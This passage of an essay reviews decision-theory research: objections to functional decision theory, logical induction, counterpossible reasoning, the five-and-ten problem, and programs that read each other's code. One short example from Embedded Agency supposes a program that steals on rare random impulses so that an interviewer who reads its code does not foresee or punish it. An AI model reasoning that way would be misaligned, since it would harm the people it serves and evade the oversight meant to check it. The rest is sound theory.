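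The specific objections are more valuable than the number of philosophers who reject FDT. Schwarz found a central ambiguity in the theory and a probably false claim about a theorem, and MacAskill gave a case that FDT's supporters were still arguing about seven years later. A forum whose members mostly find FDT attractive might have taken much longer to find these problems. Safety funders paid almost nothing for this criticism, and a researcher who ignored it would be wasting the funders' money.

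But the critics had little reason to develop the theory. MacAskill thought that very major work might fix several of its faults, but he couldn't see why anyone would do it, since every version would still violate Guaranteed Payoffs. A philosopher who agrees with him will not spend years completing FDT, and low acceptance rates give younger philosophers another reason to choose a safer topic. Universities can therefore produce good objections to FDT without doing much to improve it. MacAskill and MIRI would disagree about whether the improvements are worth funding.

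In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Wei Dai suggests that philosophers might have taken more interest in MIRI's decision theory work if MIRI had presented it as a source of new puzzles rather than a clear advance. He isn't sure that UDT is on the right track. His list of open problems includes how to handle selfish values and how people, who cannot read their own source code, should reason about whether others think as they do.

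One of Dai's puzzles concerns a population of mostly UDT agents, with a few CDT agents whom nobody can identify. Suppose 90% are UDT agents, and the agents meet in random pairs as prisoners facing the same sentences as the woman and her clone. The UDT agents stay silent, because most of their partners reason as they do, and they serve 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 years on average. The CDT agents confess and serve only 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 years. If the UDT agents confessed as well, everyone would serve five years. CDT therefore does better within the mixed population, but UDT would do better in a test that gave everybody the same theory, since UDT agents would each serve one year and CDT agents five.

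A philosopher could work on that puzzle without accepting FDT and publish the result whichever side it favoured. As far as Dai knew, nobody had definitively solved any of the problems on his list, and he had mostly stopped working on them.

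## Did philosophers neglect uncertainty about logic and mathematics?

If you have never looked up the 87,653rd digit of pi, you can sensibly say that it has a 10% chance of being a 7. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this answer, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. If the digit is in fact a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because every statement implies every mathematical truth. You are certain that 1 + 1 = 2, so you must also be certain that the digit is a 7. If the digit is not a 7, similar reasoning gives "it is a 7" a probability of zero. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses this example to introduce MIRI's main result on logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about mathematical or logical facts that an agent has not had time to work out.

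Philosophers use the term "logical omniscience" for the requirement that an agent be certain of every provable statement. The requirement arises because the standard theory, like Meacham's, divides an agent's probability among possible worlds, and a theorem is true in all of them.

An agent with limited time can't meet this demand and often shouldn't try. The statistician Leonard Savage observed in 1967 that someone who had to bet on a remote digit of pi would need to calculate it first to meet the demand, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. Suppose a $1 ticket pays $20 if the digit is a 7, and calculating the digit costs $5. With a 10% chance of a 7, the ticket is worth $2, so buying it without calculating gains $1 on average. Calculating first and buying only if the digit is a 7 loses $3.10 on average (0.1 × $19 − $5 = −$3.10). The standard theory can't describe a person who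 sensibly buys the ticket without calculating the digit.

A faster computer wouldn't remove the difficulty. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems by two MIRI researchers, points out that no program can compute probabilities that fully respect a rich enough mathematical theory. If one could, you could use it to build another program that labelled every arithmetical statement true or false without ever contradicting the axioms, and logicians showed in the 1930s that no program can do this.

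### Good, Hacking, Garber and Gaifman

Another statistician, I. J. Good, had recognised the problem by 1950 and proposed a weaker kind of consistency for limited reasoners. Savage went further and asked for a theory that would give remote digits of pi their natural probabilities and account for the effort of thinking, but he didn't supply one.

The philosopher Ian Hacking took up the problem in 1967. The usual argument for consistent probabilities is that an inconsistent person will accept a set of bets, called a Dutch book, on which she is certain to lose. But a bookmaker who knows more mathematics than you do can always arrange such bets. Suppose you will buy or sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7. If the digit is a 7, a bookmaker who has calculated it buys the ticket from you and makes 90 cents. If it isn't, the bookmaker sells you a ticket and makes 10 cents.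 So by the usual argument, you are irrational merely because you haven't calculated the digit.

Hacking proposed that your probabilities need only be consistent with what you know. You may give the digit a 10% chance of being a 7 until you work it out, when you must revise that probability. This allows for ignorance, but it doesn't determine what probability to give a statement before you have proved or refuted it. Someone who was 90% sure of a 7 for no reason would break none of Hacking's rules.

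Daniel Garber's 1983 paper dealt with a related puzzle from the history of science. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit didn't fit Newton's theory, and when Einstein showed that general relativity explained it, they counted this as strong evidence for him. Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that the standard theory can't agree. Bayes' theorem gives

P(theory | evidence) = P(evidence | theory) × P(theory) / P(evidence).

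If everyone is already certain of the evidence, both P(evidence | theory) and P(evidence) are 1, and the theory's probability stays where it was.

Garber answered that scientists had learned a logical fact, that the theory implies the orbit. He let the agent treat "the theory implies the evidence" as a separate statement that she could be unsure about. Suppose she gives the theory a 20% chance of being true. She thinks she has a 60% chance of finding such an implication if the theory is true and a 20% chance if it is false. When she finds one, the theory's probability rises to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.16), or about 43%. Garber's approach allows old evidence to count, but it doesn't explain where the 60% and 20% chances of finding an implication come from or why the first should be larger. His agent is also still omniscient about simple combinations of statements, such as "A or not A". Ellery Eells,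 the philosopher who developed the tickle defence, criticised both Garber and Hacking in 1990 and called for a weaker version of the Dutch book test.

Haim Gaifman, a logician and philosopher, defined consistent probabilities for mathematical statements in 1964, and in 2004 he adapted the idea to reasoners with limited resources. Such a reasoner considers a limited set of statements, and her probabilities have to be consistent only with the proofs she can carry out within that set.

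This makes sense of a test that computers use to find large prime numbers. Each round of the test picks a number at random and uses it to check for a sign that the candidate isn't prime. If the candidate isn't prime, at least three in four of the possible picks will reveal this, so it has less than a one in a million chance of passing ten rounds. About one in 115 odd numbers with 100 digits is prime. If you choose one of these odd numbers at random and it passes ten rounds, you can be about 99.99% sure that it is prime. Under the standard theory, the probability that this particular number is prime was 0 or 1 before the test began. Gaifman's account allows the sensible answer, but offers much less guidance on how a reasoner's probabilities should change as she considers more statements and finds longer proofs.

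### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and his MIRI colleagues adopted an idea they credit to Hacking and Eells, that a limited reasoner should be hard to exploit. To specify how hard, they used computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory calculations need. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had argued in 2013 that philosophers needed this theory to make progress on logical omniscience.

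Imagine every mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner posts prices at which she will buy or sell shares. A price of 10 cents means she gives the statement a 10% probability. Meanwhile, a slow theorem-prover adds to a list of proved statements. On day n, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

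Traders are computer programs that bet against the reasoner. Each must work out its orders for day n within a number of steps that is polynomial in n, such as n³. Computer scientists use polynomial time as a rough standard for what is feasible. On day 100, a limit of n³ allows a million steps, while an exponential limit of 2ⁿ would allow about 10³⁰.

One of the paper's examples is a trader who places these orders:

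| Statement | Price | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | 90 cents | Buy 4 shares |
| 1 + 1 ≠ 2 | 5 cents | Sell 3 shares |
| Goldbach's conjecture | 98 cents | Sell 1 share |

The trader spends $3.60 and receives $1.13, so it pays $2.47 overall. Once the prover reaches "1 + 1 = 2", the four shares are worth $4 and the three it sold are worthless. If Goldbach's conjecture, an unproved claim about prime numbers, is true, the trader owes $1 and has made 53 cents, and if it is false, the trader has made $1.53. The trader needs no information about the conjecture to profit, because the reasoner priced simple arithmetic badly.

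A trader exploits the market if its possible gains are unlimited while its possible losses stay below a fixed amount. These gains and losses are found by valuing its holdings each day in every way consistent with the statements proved so far. Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a trader buys one share a day, and the statement is proved on day 10. Until then, the trader can lose at most $5. It is $50 ahead by day 100 and $500 ahead by day 1,000, so it exploits the market. A gambler who recovers each loss with a larger bet doesn't exploit the market, because his possible losses have no limit.

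A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no polynomial-time trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can be one and described how to build it. The program goes through a list of all such traders, gives each a budget, and combines them into a single trader, with less weight on those further down the list. Each day it searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain almost nothing.

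The search always succeeds because the traders' orders must change continuously with the price. If orders could jump, traders might buy the statement "my price today is below 50 cents" at any price below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or more, so they would trade at every price. When their orders change continuously, there is a price close to 50 cents at which they don't trade.

### Digits of pi, and other things a logical inductor learns

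Suppose each statement in a series claims that a particular digit of pi is a 7, and the digits are too remote for any trader to calculate in time. If the reasoner keeps pricing these statements at 6 cents, a trader can buy one share, wait for the prover to settle it, and then buy another. A thousand shares cost $60 and, if one digit in ten is a 7, pay about $100. The trader can repeat this forever with only one unsettled share at a time. If the price stays at 15 cents instead, a trader who sells shares makes about $50 per thousand.

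The reasoner must therefore learn to price such statements at about 10 cents, as Savage wanted. When the prover reaches a particular digit, the price of the statement about it moves to $1 or to zero. The result assumes that no trader has a quick way to pick out the digits that are 7s, which seems true of pi, though nobody has proved it.

Garrabrant and colleagues designed their criterion to meet only two requirements: a program must be able to compute the prices, and traders must be unable to exploit them. They proved that ten other properties follow, including several that philosophers had asked for. One is that the prices become consistent in the long run. If a statement's price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so every price must settle. The final prices must obey the laws of probability for a similar reason. Suppose a trader buys ten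 shares in each of two statements, at 20 and 30 cents, for a total of $5. If the prover then shows that at least one statement is true, the trader's shares are worth at least $10, even if nobody ever finds out which.

A simple program can eventually assign every theorem a probability of 100%, by starting every statement at zero and changing this to 100% when it finds a proof. A logical inductor can also assign high probabilities to theorems before anyone has proved them, which is harder. For example, a very slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. For each input n, running the program would prove that the output is 0, 1 or 2, but this might take a million years. A logical inductor learns the pattern and, once n is large enough, assigns the nth such statement a high probability by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician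 G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting the rest.

The philosopher Gaifman proposed in 1964 that someone who keeps checking cases of a general claim, and finds that it always holds, should approach certainty that it is true. No program can do this and also become consistent in the long run, so a logical inductor doesn't do it.

### What the guarantees leave out

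All these results are about what happens eventually. If you change a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days, it is still a logical inductor. It could price "1 + 1 = 2" at one cent for the first million days and still satisfy the criterion, so the criterion doesn't constrain the price on the day you have to make a decision.

You can't fix this by calculating how long to wait. Suppose a program could calculate, for any statement and any threshold below $1, a day after which the statement's price must stay above the threshold if the statement is a theorem. The price of a statement that isn't a theorem settles below $1, so it would eventually miss one of these deadlines. By watching for missed deadlines while searching for proofs, you could find out whether any given statement is a theorem. Logicians have shown that no program can do this.

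The algorithm is also extremely slow, and it can't focus on the statements that matter for a decision, so it doesn't resolve Savage's question about when thinking is worth the effort. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm also doesn't settle which starting point updateless decision theory (UDT) should use in the pi version of counterfactual mugging, where the price of "odd" might be 50 cents on an early day and zero later.

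### Work since 2016

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues presented a shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), at a conference for philosophers, economists and computer scientists. In it, they concede that it is hard to see how their algorithm changes its beliefs, and that someone might find a more principled account. *Embedded Agency* calls logical induction "an early attempt".

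*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, 2023) moves from beliefs to choices. The agent faces one decision after another, including bets on digits of pi and games against other agents. Each hypothesis recommends an option and predicts its reward. On this theory, a rational agent keeps testing every hypothesis that it can compute efficiently, and follows those whose recommendations bring the predicted reward. This is closer to what a designer needs, but the theory describes behavior over an endless series of decisions, so it offers little help with a choice that an agent will face only once, such as whether to pay in counterfactual mugging.

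Researchers were still using these ideas in 2026. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey written to bring mathematicians into the field, presents logical induction as one answer to the problem of logical uncertainty. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) cites logical induction and proposes a limited form of the Dutch book test as a training objective for language models. Garrabrant and colleagues had suggested in 2016 that their theory might lead to practical methods, much as useful forecasting methods resemble an ideal predictor that nobody can compute.

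Current AI systems could use help judging mathematics they haven't yet done. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on 100 conjectures in geometric analysis. The model substantially overestimated its ability to resolve them, although it had some success in ranking which were more promising. Its confidence that it could settle a conjecture is different from the probability that the conjecture is true, but both are forecasts about the result of reasoning the model hasn't finished. A guarantee about the distant future wouldn't have improved either forecast.

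It is less clear how much philosophers have used logical induction. Oesterheld is a computer scientist, and the two papers from 2026 are about mathematics and machine learning, so none of this work shows whether philosophers use it. Philosophers did keep studying uncertainty about logic. Jan Sprenger wrote about the problem of old evidence in 2015, and Richard Pettigrew's *Logical Ignorance and Logical Learning* (2021) builds on Hacking's idea to give rules for changing your probabilities when you learn a logical fact. Philosophers like Pettigrew mostly want to know which beliefs are reasonable for a person who hasn't worked out all the logic, and they can answer that without an algorithm.

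### Supposing something impossible

An agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) needs more than probabilities for mathematical statements. She also has to consider counterpossible questions, such as what would follow if her decision function returned an output that it cannot return.

People answer some questions of this kind quite well. In 1993, a mathematician could have told you that if Fermat's last theorem were false, there would be elliptic curves of a certain unusual type. A proof a year later showed that the theorem could not be false, but the mathematician's answer still seems better than "then 1 would equal 2".

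A logical inductor can imitate the mathematician up to a point. It finds the probability of B, supposing A, by dividing the price of "A and B" by the price of A. This works while A has a substantial price. Once the prover has refuted A, both prices approach zero and their ratio could be almost anything. Garrabrant and colleagues have no guarantee that the answers will be reasonable. An agent who knew her own code well could therefore lose the ability to consider acts she wasn't going to choose.

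Using the ratio is also a problem when the price of A is substantial. The ratio measures how strongly A is evidence for B, so an agent who used it would be following evidential decision theory (EDT). She would take one box when facing the predictor who only checks for a gene, whereas an FDT agent is supposed to take both.

Philosophers have two main accounts of counterpossibles. Stalnaker and Lewis accepted the older one, on which they are all trivially true. "If A were so, B would be so" is true when B holds in the possible worlds most like ours in which A holds. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, so nothing can make the conditional false. This account is simple, and it fits how mathematicians prove something impossible by deriving a contradiction from it. But it is useless for FDT, because an agent who takes both boxes would have to accept both that she would have received a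 million dollars if her function had returned "one box" and that she would have received nothing.

Daniel Nolan's 1997 paper *Impossible Worlds* defends the other account. Thomas Hobbes tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compasses, which is impossible. Nolan points out that if Hobbes had secretly succeeded, sick children in South America would not have cared. That seems true, and "they would have cared" seems false, so the two conditionals can't both be trivially true. Nolan therefore adds impossible worlds to the possible ones. On his account, a counterpossible is true if its second part holds in the impossible worlds most like ours where its first part holds. Francesco Berto and Mark Jago's 2019 book, also called *Impossible Worlds*, develops the idea and applies it to knowledge and belief.

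This gives FDT's conditionals a meaning, but an agent also needs to know which impossible worlds are most like ours. In some of them, both her function and the predictor's model of her return "one box", while in others only her function does. Let s be the probability that the prediction would change if her output did. Taking one box is worth s × $1,000,000 − $1,000 more than taking both, so she should take one box if s is above 0.1%, a threshold so low that she hardly needs a theory of impossible worlds to decide.

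Other problems are less forgiving. Suppose that two similar but not identical programs decide for two prisoners, who face the same sentences as Schwarz's woman and her clone. Let s now be the probability that the other program's output would change if yours did, and suppose that otherwise it is equally likely to confess or stay silent. If the outputs change together, silence saves your prisoner four years (he serves one instead of five). If they don't, silence costs him either one year (one instead of none) or five (ten instead of five), which is three on average. Your program should therefore stay silent if

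4s > 3(1 − s),

which means that s must be more than 3/7, or about 43%. To program the machine, you would need to know whether s is 20% or 80%. A theory that leaves the similarity of impossible worlds to be judged case by case can't tell you. It would help to run both programs on a thousand other problems and see how often they agree, but that measures a correlation, and FDT is supposed to distinguish a correlation from a dependence.

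### Schwarz's three worries

Schwarz raised several of these difficulties in his referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. One of his worries is that everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. Mathematicians are willing to infer anything they can derive from a supposition, even a contradiction. If FDT's suppositions work the same way, supposing that FDT recommends two boxes would imply that the opaque box is empty, and also that it contains a million dollars and a round square.

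If a defender let the agent draw only the conclusions she can reach in a few steps, the agent's choice would depend on where she stopped. A simple program might also need only a few steps to show that it won't take one box. The 1993 mathematician could reason from the falsity of Fermat's theorem because nobody yet knew a short way to derive a contradiction from it.

Schwarz also argues that the agent's beliefs would violate the rules of probability. When the agent supposes that her function returns "one box", she presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that the function returns something else. She is then certain of some statements while denying what they imply.

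This worry seems less serious than the other two, because logical inductors break the same rule. On any given day, they can treat the axioms as certain and a theorem as uncertain. If limited agents can never be fully consistent, the inconsistency of FDT's followers is no special objection to FDT. But Garrabrant and colleagues replaced full consistency with a weaker standard and proved that a program can meet it. Nobody has done the same for beliefs under an impossible supposition, so FDT's supporters can't simply rely on that result.

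The remaining worry is that nothing determines what else an agent should hold fixed when she supposes that FDT gives a different answer to a problem. If she doesn't hold fixed its answers to other problems, FDT may recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act elsewhere. Suppose a program uses the same code for Newcomb's problem and for deciding whether to pick up a $10 note from the pavement. To evaluate leaving the note, it supposes that the code returns "leave the money". If that supposition extends to Newcomb's problem, the program also counts the benefit of leaving the $1,000 and finding a million dollars in the other box, so it leaves the $10 note for no good reason.

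FDT's defenders can point out that causal theories face a version of this problem. If your act was determined long ago, a causal decision theorist also has to decide how much of the past to change when she supposes that you acted differently. That is a fair point against anyone who thinks causal conditionals are entirely clear. But people can test many causal claims by changing one thing and watching what happens to another, which they can't do with the output of a mathematical function.

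Schwarz suggests avoiding impossible suppositions. The agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box in this problem. Such agents could exist, so her beliefs could remain consistent. But she still has to decide what else would be true if she were that kind of agent. If that includes having the gene for it, the theory gives the same advice as EDT. If it includes only what her own dispositions cause, the theory resembles Gauthier's or Fisher's, and her twin on another planet is unaffected. FDT's supporters want an answer between these two, in which her twin changes and her genes don't. Supposing that everyone who runs her program takes one box would give that answer for exact copies, but it wouldn't help with the two programs written by different people.

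### How neglected was each problem?

By 1990, philosophers had identified logical omniscience as a fault in the standard theory, explained why the Dutch book argument was too strict, and called for the kind of replacement that MIRI later built. A safety researcher who ignored Hacking and Eells would have had to rediscover the central idea of logical induction.

Safety researchers made most of the progress on the harder part of the problem, which is finding an algorithm that gives reasonable probabilities to statements before anyone has proved them. Logical induction is a theorem about a question that Savage and Hacking left open, so it is probably the best counterexample to the claim that philosophers had already done the work. But it solves the problem only for an agent with unlimited time to compute. Savage also raised the question of when to stop thinking, which researchers, including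 AI researchers outside the safety field, have studied but not solved.

Philosophers have also studied counterpossibles without resolving them. Garrabrant and colleagues cite five philosophical works on them from 1990 to 2014 and still describe a satisfactory treatment as elusive. Most of that literature is about when a counterpossible is true, and none of it explains how to calculate s. That narrower question seems close to neglected. Philosophers who reject FDT have little reason to work on it, and MIRI's progress on logical uncertainty has not yet produced an answer.

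## What did self-reference and agents that read each other's code add?

A program that can read its own code may be able to work out what it will choose before it has finished choosing. *Embedded Agency* shows how badly this can go, even when the choice is easy. In its example, a program can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and its only goal is to get more money. It spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds one in which x is more than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

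Those instructions look sensible, but if the search is long enough, the program takes the $5. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, which applies to any standard system of proof that includes ordinary arithmetic:

If the system proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then it also proves P.

Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0".

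1. Suppose P is provable. The program finds the proof, sees that $5 is more than $0, and takes the $5.
2. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well, because in standard logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. The program can prove this by studying its own code, and by Löb's theorem it can therefore prove P.

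The program then finds the proof and takes the $5. P is true, so the program hasn't made a logical mistake, but P is true only because the program acted on it. More computing time wouldn't help. Researchers call this the five-and-ten problem.

### Why doubt doesn't cure it

Replacing proofs with probabilities, an obvious repair, gives a program that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) the same problem a logical inductor has when it supposes something already refuted. If the program knows from its code that it will take the $5, its probability of getting $10, given that it takes the $10, is zero divided by zero.

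*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), an earlier MIRI paper, considers giving the program some doubt about its own act and finds the result unsatisfactory. Suppose the program takes the $5 unless a cosmic ray hits its circuits, and a hit also causes $100 of damage. If it takes the $10, it must have been hit, so it ends up $90 worse off. If it takes the $5, it ends up $5 better off. It therefore takes the $5 on the basis of accurate estimates.

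This is the medical objection to EDT in a new setting. Taking the $10 is a sign of damage but doesn't cause it, so causal decision theory (CDT) recommends taking it. A causal decision theorist can treat the original problem the same way, setting the program's act by hand and seeing that it gets whichever note it takes. But she can do this because she is outside the problem and has already separated the program from its surroundings. A program that models itself as part of the world has to draw that boundary itself, and people disagree about where it goes if the world also contains copies of the program.

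The program could also occasionally try each act at random, and would soon learn that the $10 note is worth $10. *Embedded Agency* describes a case in which such experiments are misleading. A program applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. If the program steals only on rare random impulses, the interviewer may not foresee the theft or may not think it worth punishing. The program could then conclude that stealing is profitable, but if it made stealing its normal policy, it wouldn't get the job.

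### Predicting your own choice

Spohn, and later Levi, claimed that people have no probabilities for acts they are still considering. The debate over this claim began in the 1970s, and Levi's slogan for it was "deliberation crowds out prediction". Spohn noticed that the claim threatens EDT, because the usual definition of P(result | act) divides by P(act). The same division causes a problem for the five-and-ten program.

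Spohn's argument, which Rabinowicz reconstructs in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, starts from the idea that your probabilities are the prices at which you would bet. The two banknotes can illustrate it. Suppose a ticket costs $60 and pays $66 if you take the $5 note. You should buy it and take the $5, because you then end up $11 ahead instead of $10. You have paid 91 cents for each dollar of the prize, as if you were almost sure to take the $5. Now suppose a ticket costs $1 and pays $5 if you take the $5 note. It costs only 20 cents for each dollar of the prize, but you should refuse it, because using it would leave you only $9 ahead. Your decision depends on whether the ticket's profit exceeds the $5 you lose by not taking the $10 note, so the bets don't reveal any probability.

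Rabinowicz replies that such bets measure the probability poorly because they change what you will do, but that the probability may still exist. He also thinks EDT could work without that probability, since you might know how likely a result is given an act without having any view on how likely the act is. Levi defended the thesis again in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, and Alan Hájek argued against it in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016).

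Joyce accepts probabilities for one's own acts but thinks they are unusual, because if you are free to choose, a belief about what you will decide is self-fulfilling. You are therefore entitled to ignore evidence about what you are likely to do. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, argue that Joyce and Levi mostly disagree about words, because both think a deliberating agent stands in a special relation to her own pending choice. They trace this idea to Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1929 that when you deliberate, "if I do p, q will result" can be read as "either not-p or q". This conditional defeats the five-and-ten program. But Ramsey added that you are not trying to discover whether p is true, because it is in your power to make it true or false. The program establishes its conditional about the $10 by discovering that it won't take the $10, so Ramsey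 had a good diagnosis more than eighty years before MIRI's researchers discussed the problem.

Turning his diagnosis into a repair is harder. In Joyce's model of deliberation, an agent grows more confident that she will do whatever looks best, and this confidence is self-fulfilling. This works if what looks best doesn't depend on what she is going to do. In the five-and-ten problem it does, so the program's low estimate of what taking the $10 would yield is self-fulfilling too. A programmer also can't simply make the program ignore forecasts of its own behaviour, because it never uses one as a separate premise. It reasons from its code, and if the programmer stops it from doing so, it may no longer recognise that another machine is running the same program.

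Gaifman's *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice* (1999) comes closest to addressing the general problem. In his example, Adam may take one box containing $10 or two boxes containing $20 in total, and a perfectly trustworthy man promises him another $100 if he chooses irrationally. Taking one box seems irrational, but earning the bonus would make it rational, so it wouldn't earn the bonus. The same reasoning then applies to taking both. Gaifman compares this to the sentence "this sentence is false". His solution is to exclude the promise from Adam's deliberation, so Adam should take the $20. He proposes a general principle against such cycles and derives Levi's and Spohn's conclusions from it.

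*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) suggests that when an agent is free to choose, an outside observer may also be unable to predict her act, even with full information about her and even if she does nothing at random. For example, nobody can give an accurate prediction to a program that does the opposite of whatever prediction it hears.

### Programs that read each other's code

Some cycles are useful when there are two programs. In the game that illustrated Gauthier's theory, two players get $2 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting pays $1 more whatever the other player does. Now suppose each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's code before choosing.

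*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces this idea to the 1980s. R. Preston McAfee, in a 1984 paper on computability in economics, and J. V. Howard, in 1988, each described a program, now nicknamed CliqueBot, that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs such that neither player would do better by submitting a different one. Two copies of CliqueBot are in equilibrium because each player earns $2, and a player who submitted any other program would meet defection and get at most $1.

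CliqueBot is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the programs defect. A program could instead run its opponent's code to see what the opponent will do, but if the opponent does the same, neither ever finishes.

Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Nobody can cheat FairBot as long as its system of proof proves only truths. It isn't obvious what two FairBots do, since both cooperating and both defecting look consistent. Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove that they cooperate. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates", and write □ for "it is provable that". Each of these lines is provable:

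1. □A → B, and □B → A, because each program cooperates if it can prove that the other does.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B), which follows from line 1.
3. □(A and B) → (A and B), because a proof of "A and B" gives a proof of each part.
4. A and B, by Löb's theorem.

Both programs find the proof, so both cooperate. Their code doesn't have to match, and they can even be written in different programming languages.

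FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and so misses out on an extra $1. PrudentBot corrects this by cooperating only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. The table shows how many dollars each program on the left wins against each program along the top.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
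|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against all five, but no program is best against every possible opponent. For example, PrudentBot does worse than CooperateBot against a program that cooperates only with CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues looked for a useful definition of the best program but ran into several obstacles, much as Luca Anderlini and David Canning had in earlier work on games between computer programs.

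CDT already recommends submitting FairBot over DefectBot if you expect to meet another FairBot, because your choice of program causes the other program to cooperate. FairBot itself follows a fixed rule and doesn't compare the results of different acts. Barasz and colleagues call the game analogous to Newcomb's problem and say that alternatives to CDT and EDT inspired their work, but their theorem doesn't show that any of those alternatives is correct. A program that compared cooperating and defecting after reading the other's code would have to work out what the other would do in each case, and a spurious proof could again mislead it.

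Löb's theorem also makes it harder for a program to trust its successor. Suppose a program will switch on a more capable successor only if it can prove that the successor's acts will be safe, and the successor acts whenever it proves that an act is safe. The first program must then prove that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same proof system, that system would have to prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for statements it has not yet proved. But by Löb's theorem, a system that could do this for every statement would prove every statement, including 0 = 1. *Embedded Agency* reports only partial solutions. A program that trusts its later self without such a proof may put off a task forever, because it can always leave the task for later.

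### Limited time, simulation and oracles

A real program can't search through every proof, so suppose FairBot checks only proofs of up to k characters. In his 2016 paper on bounded agents, Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and showed that two copies of this FairBot cooperate if k is large enough. This isn't obvious, because a short proof has to cover a search through all proofs of that length, including itself. Barasz and colleagues had expected the result, since logicians already knew of similar versions of the theorem. A naive search is still hopeless, because with an alphabet of 50 symbols there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 characters to check.

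In 2019, Oesterheld found a method that takes less computation and uses simulation instead of proof. His program cooperates with a small probability, say 5%, regardless of its opponent. Otherwise it runs the opponent's code against itself and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, but the chain has a 5% chance of stopping at every step, so it is 20 programs long on average. The chain always ends with a program that cooperates, and every earlier program copies that result. A player who submits DefectBot instead gets $3 with a probability of 5% and $1 otherwise, or $1.10 on average, compared with $2 for cooperating. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) examines what happens when players choose different programs of this general kind, including proof-based ones.

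Reflective oracles deal with loops more abstractly. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) describes one that can answer questions about programs that consult the same oracle, such as "is this program more than 50% likely to output 1?" A program could ask that question about itself and then do the opposite of the answer. The oracle avoids a contradiction by answering yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. When the probability is exactly 50%, the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

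*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) solved a problem that the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had studied in 1993. To learn how opponents behave, each player should start with a list of possible strategies that includes the ones the opponents actually use. But an opponent who is also learning from such a list may be too complicated to be on the player's list. The paper uses reflective oracles to construct a list that includes the players who reason with it. Under a suitable learning rule, the players end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy.

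The 2016 solution is purely theoretical. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) continues the work with oracles whose answers a program can approach by repeatedly correcting its guesses. The paper describes the assumption that all players share the same oracle as hard to justify. That assumption may be more reasonable for parts of a single mind than for rival companies' machines.

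### Work from 2025 and 2026

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, used the proof-checking software Lean to verify many of these results. They also settled an open question about a trusting variant of FairBot that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. This exchange turns FairBot into the trusting program, so the two must choose opposite acts when they meet. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects, so FairBot defects and the trusting program cooperates and gets nothing. The same exchange turns the proof that two FairBots cooperate into a proof that two trusting programs defect, so changing the default from suspicion to trust reduces cooperation.

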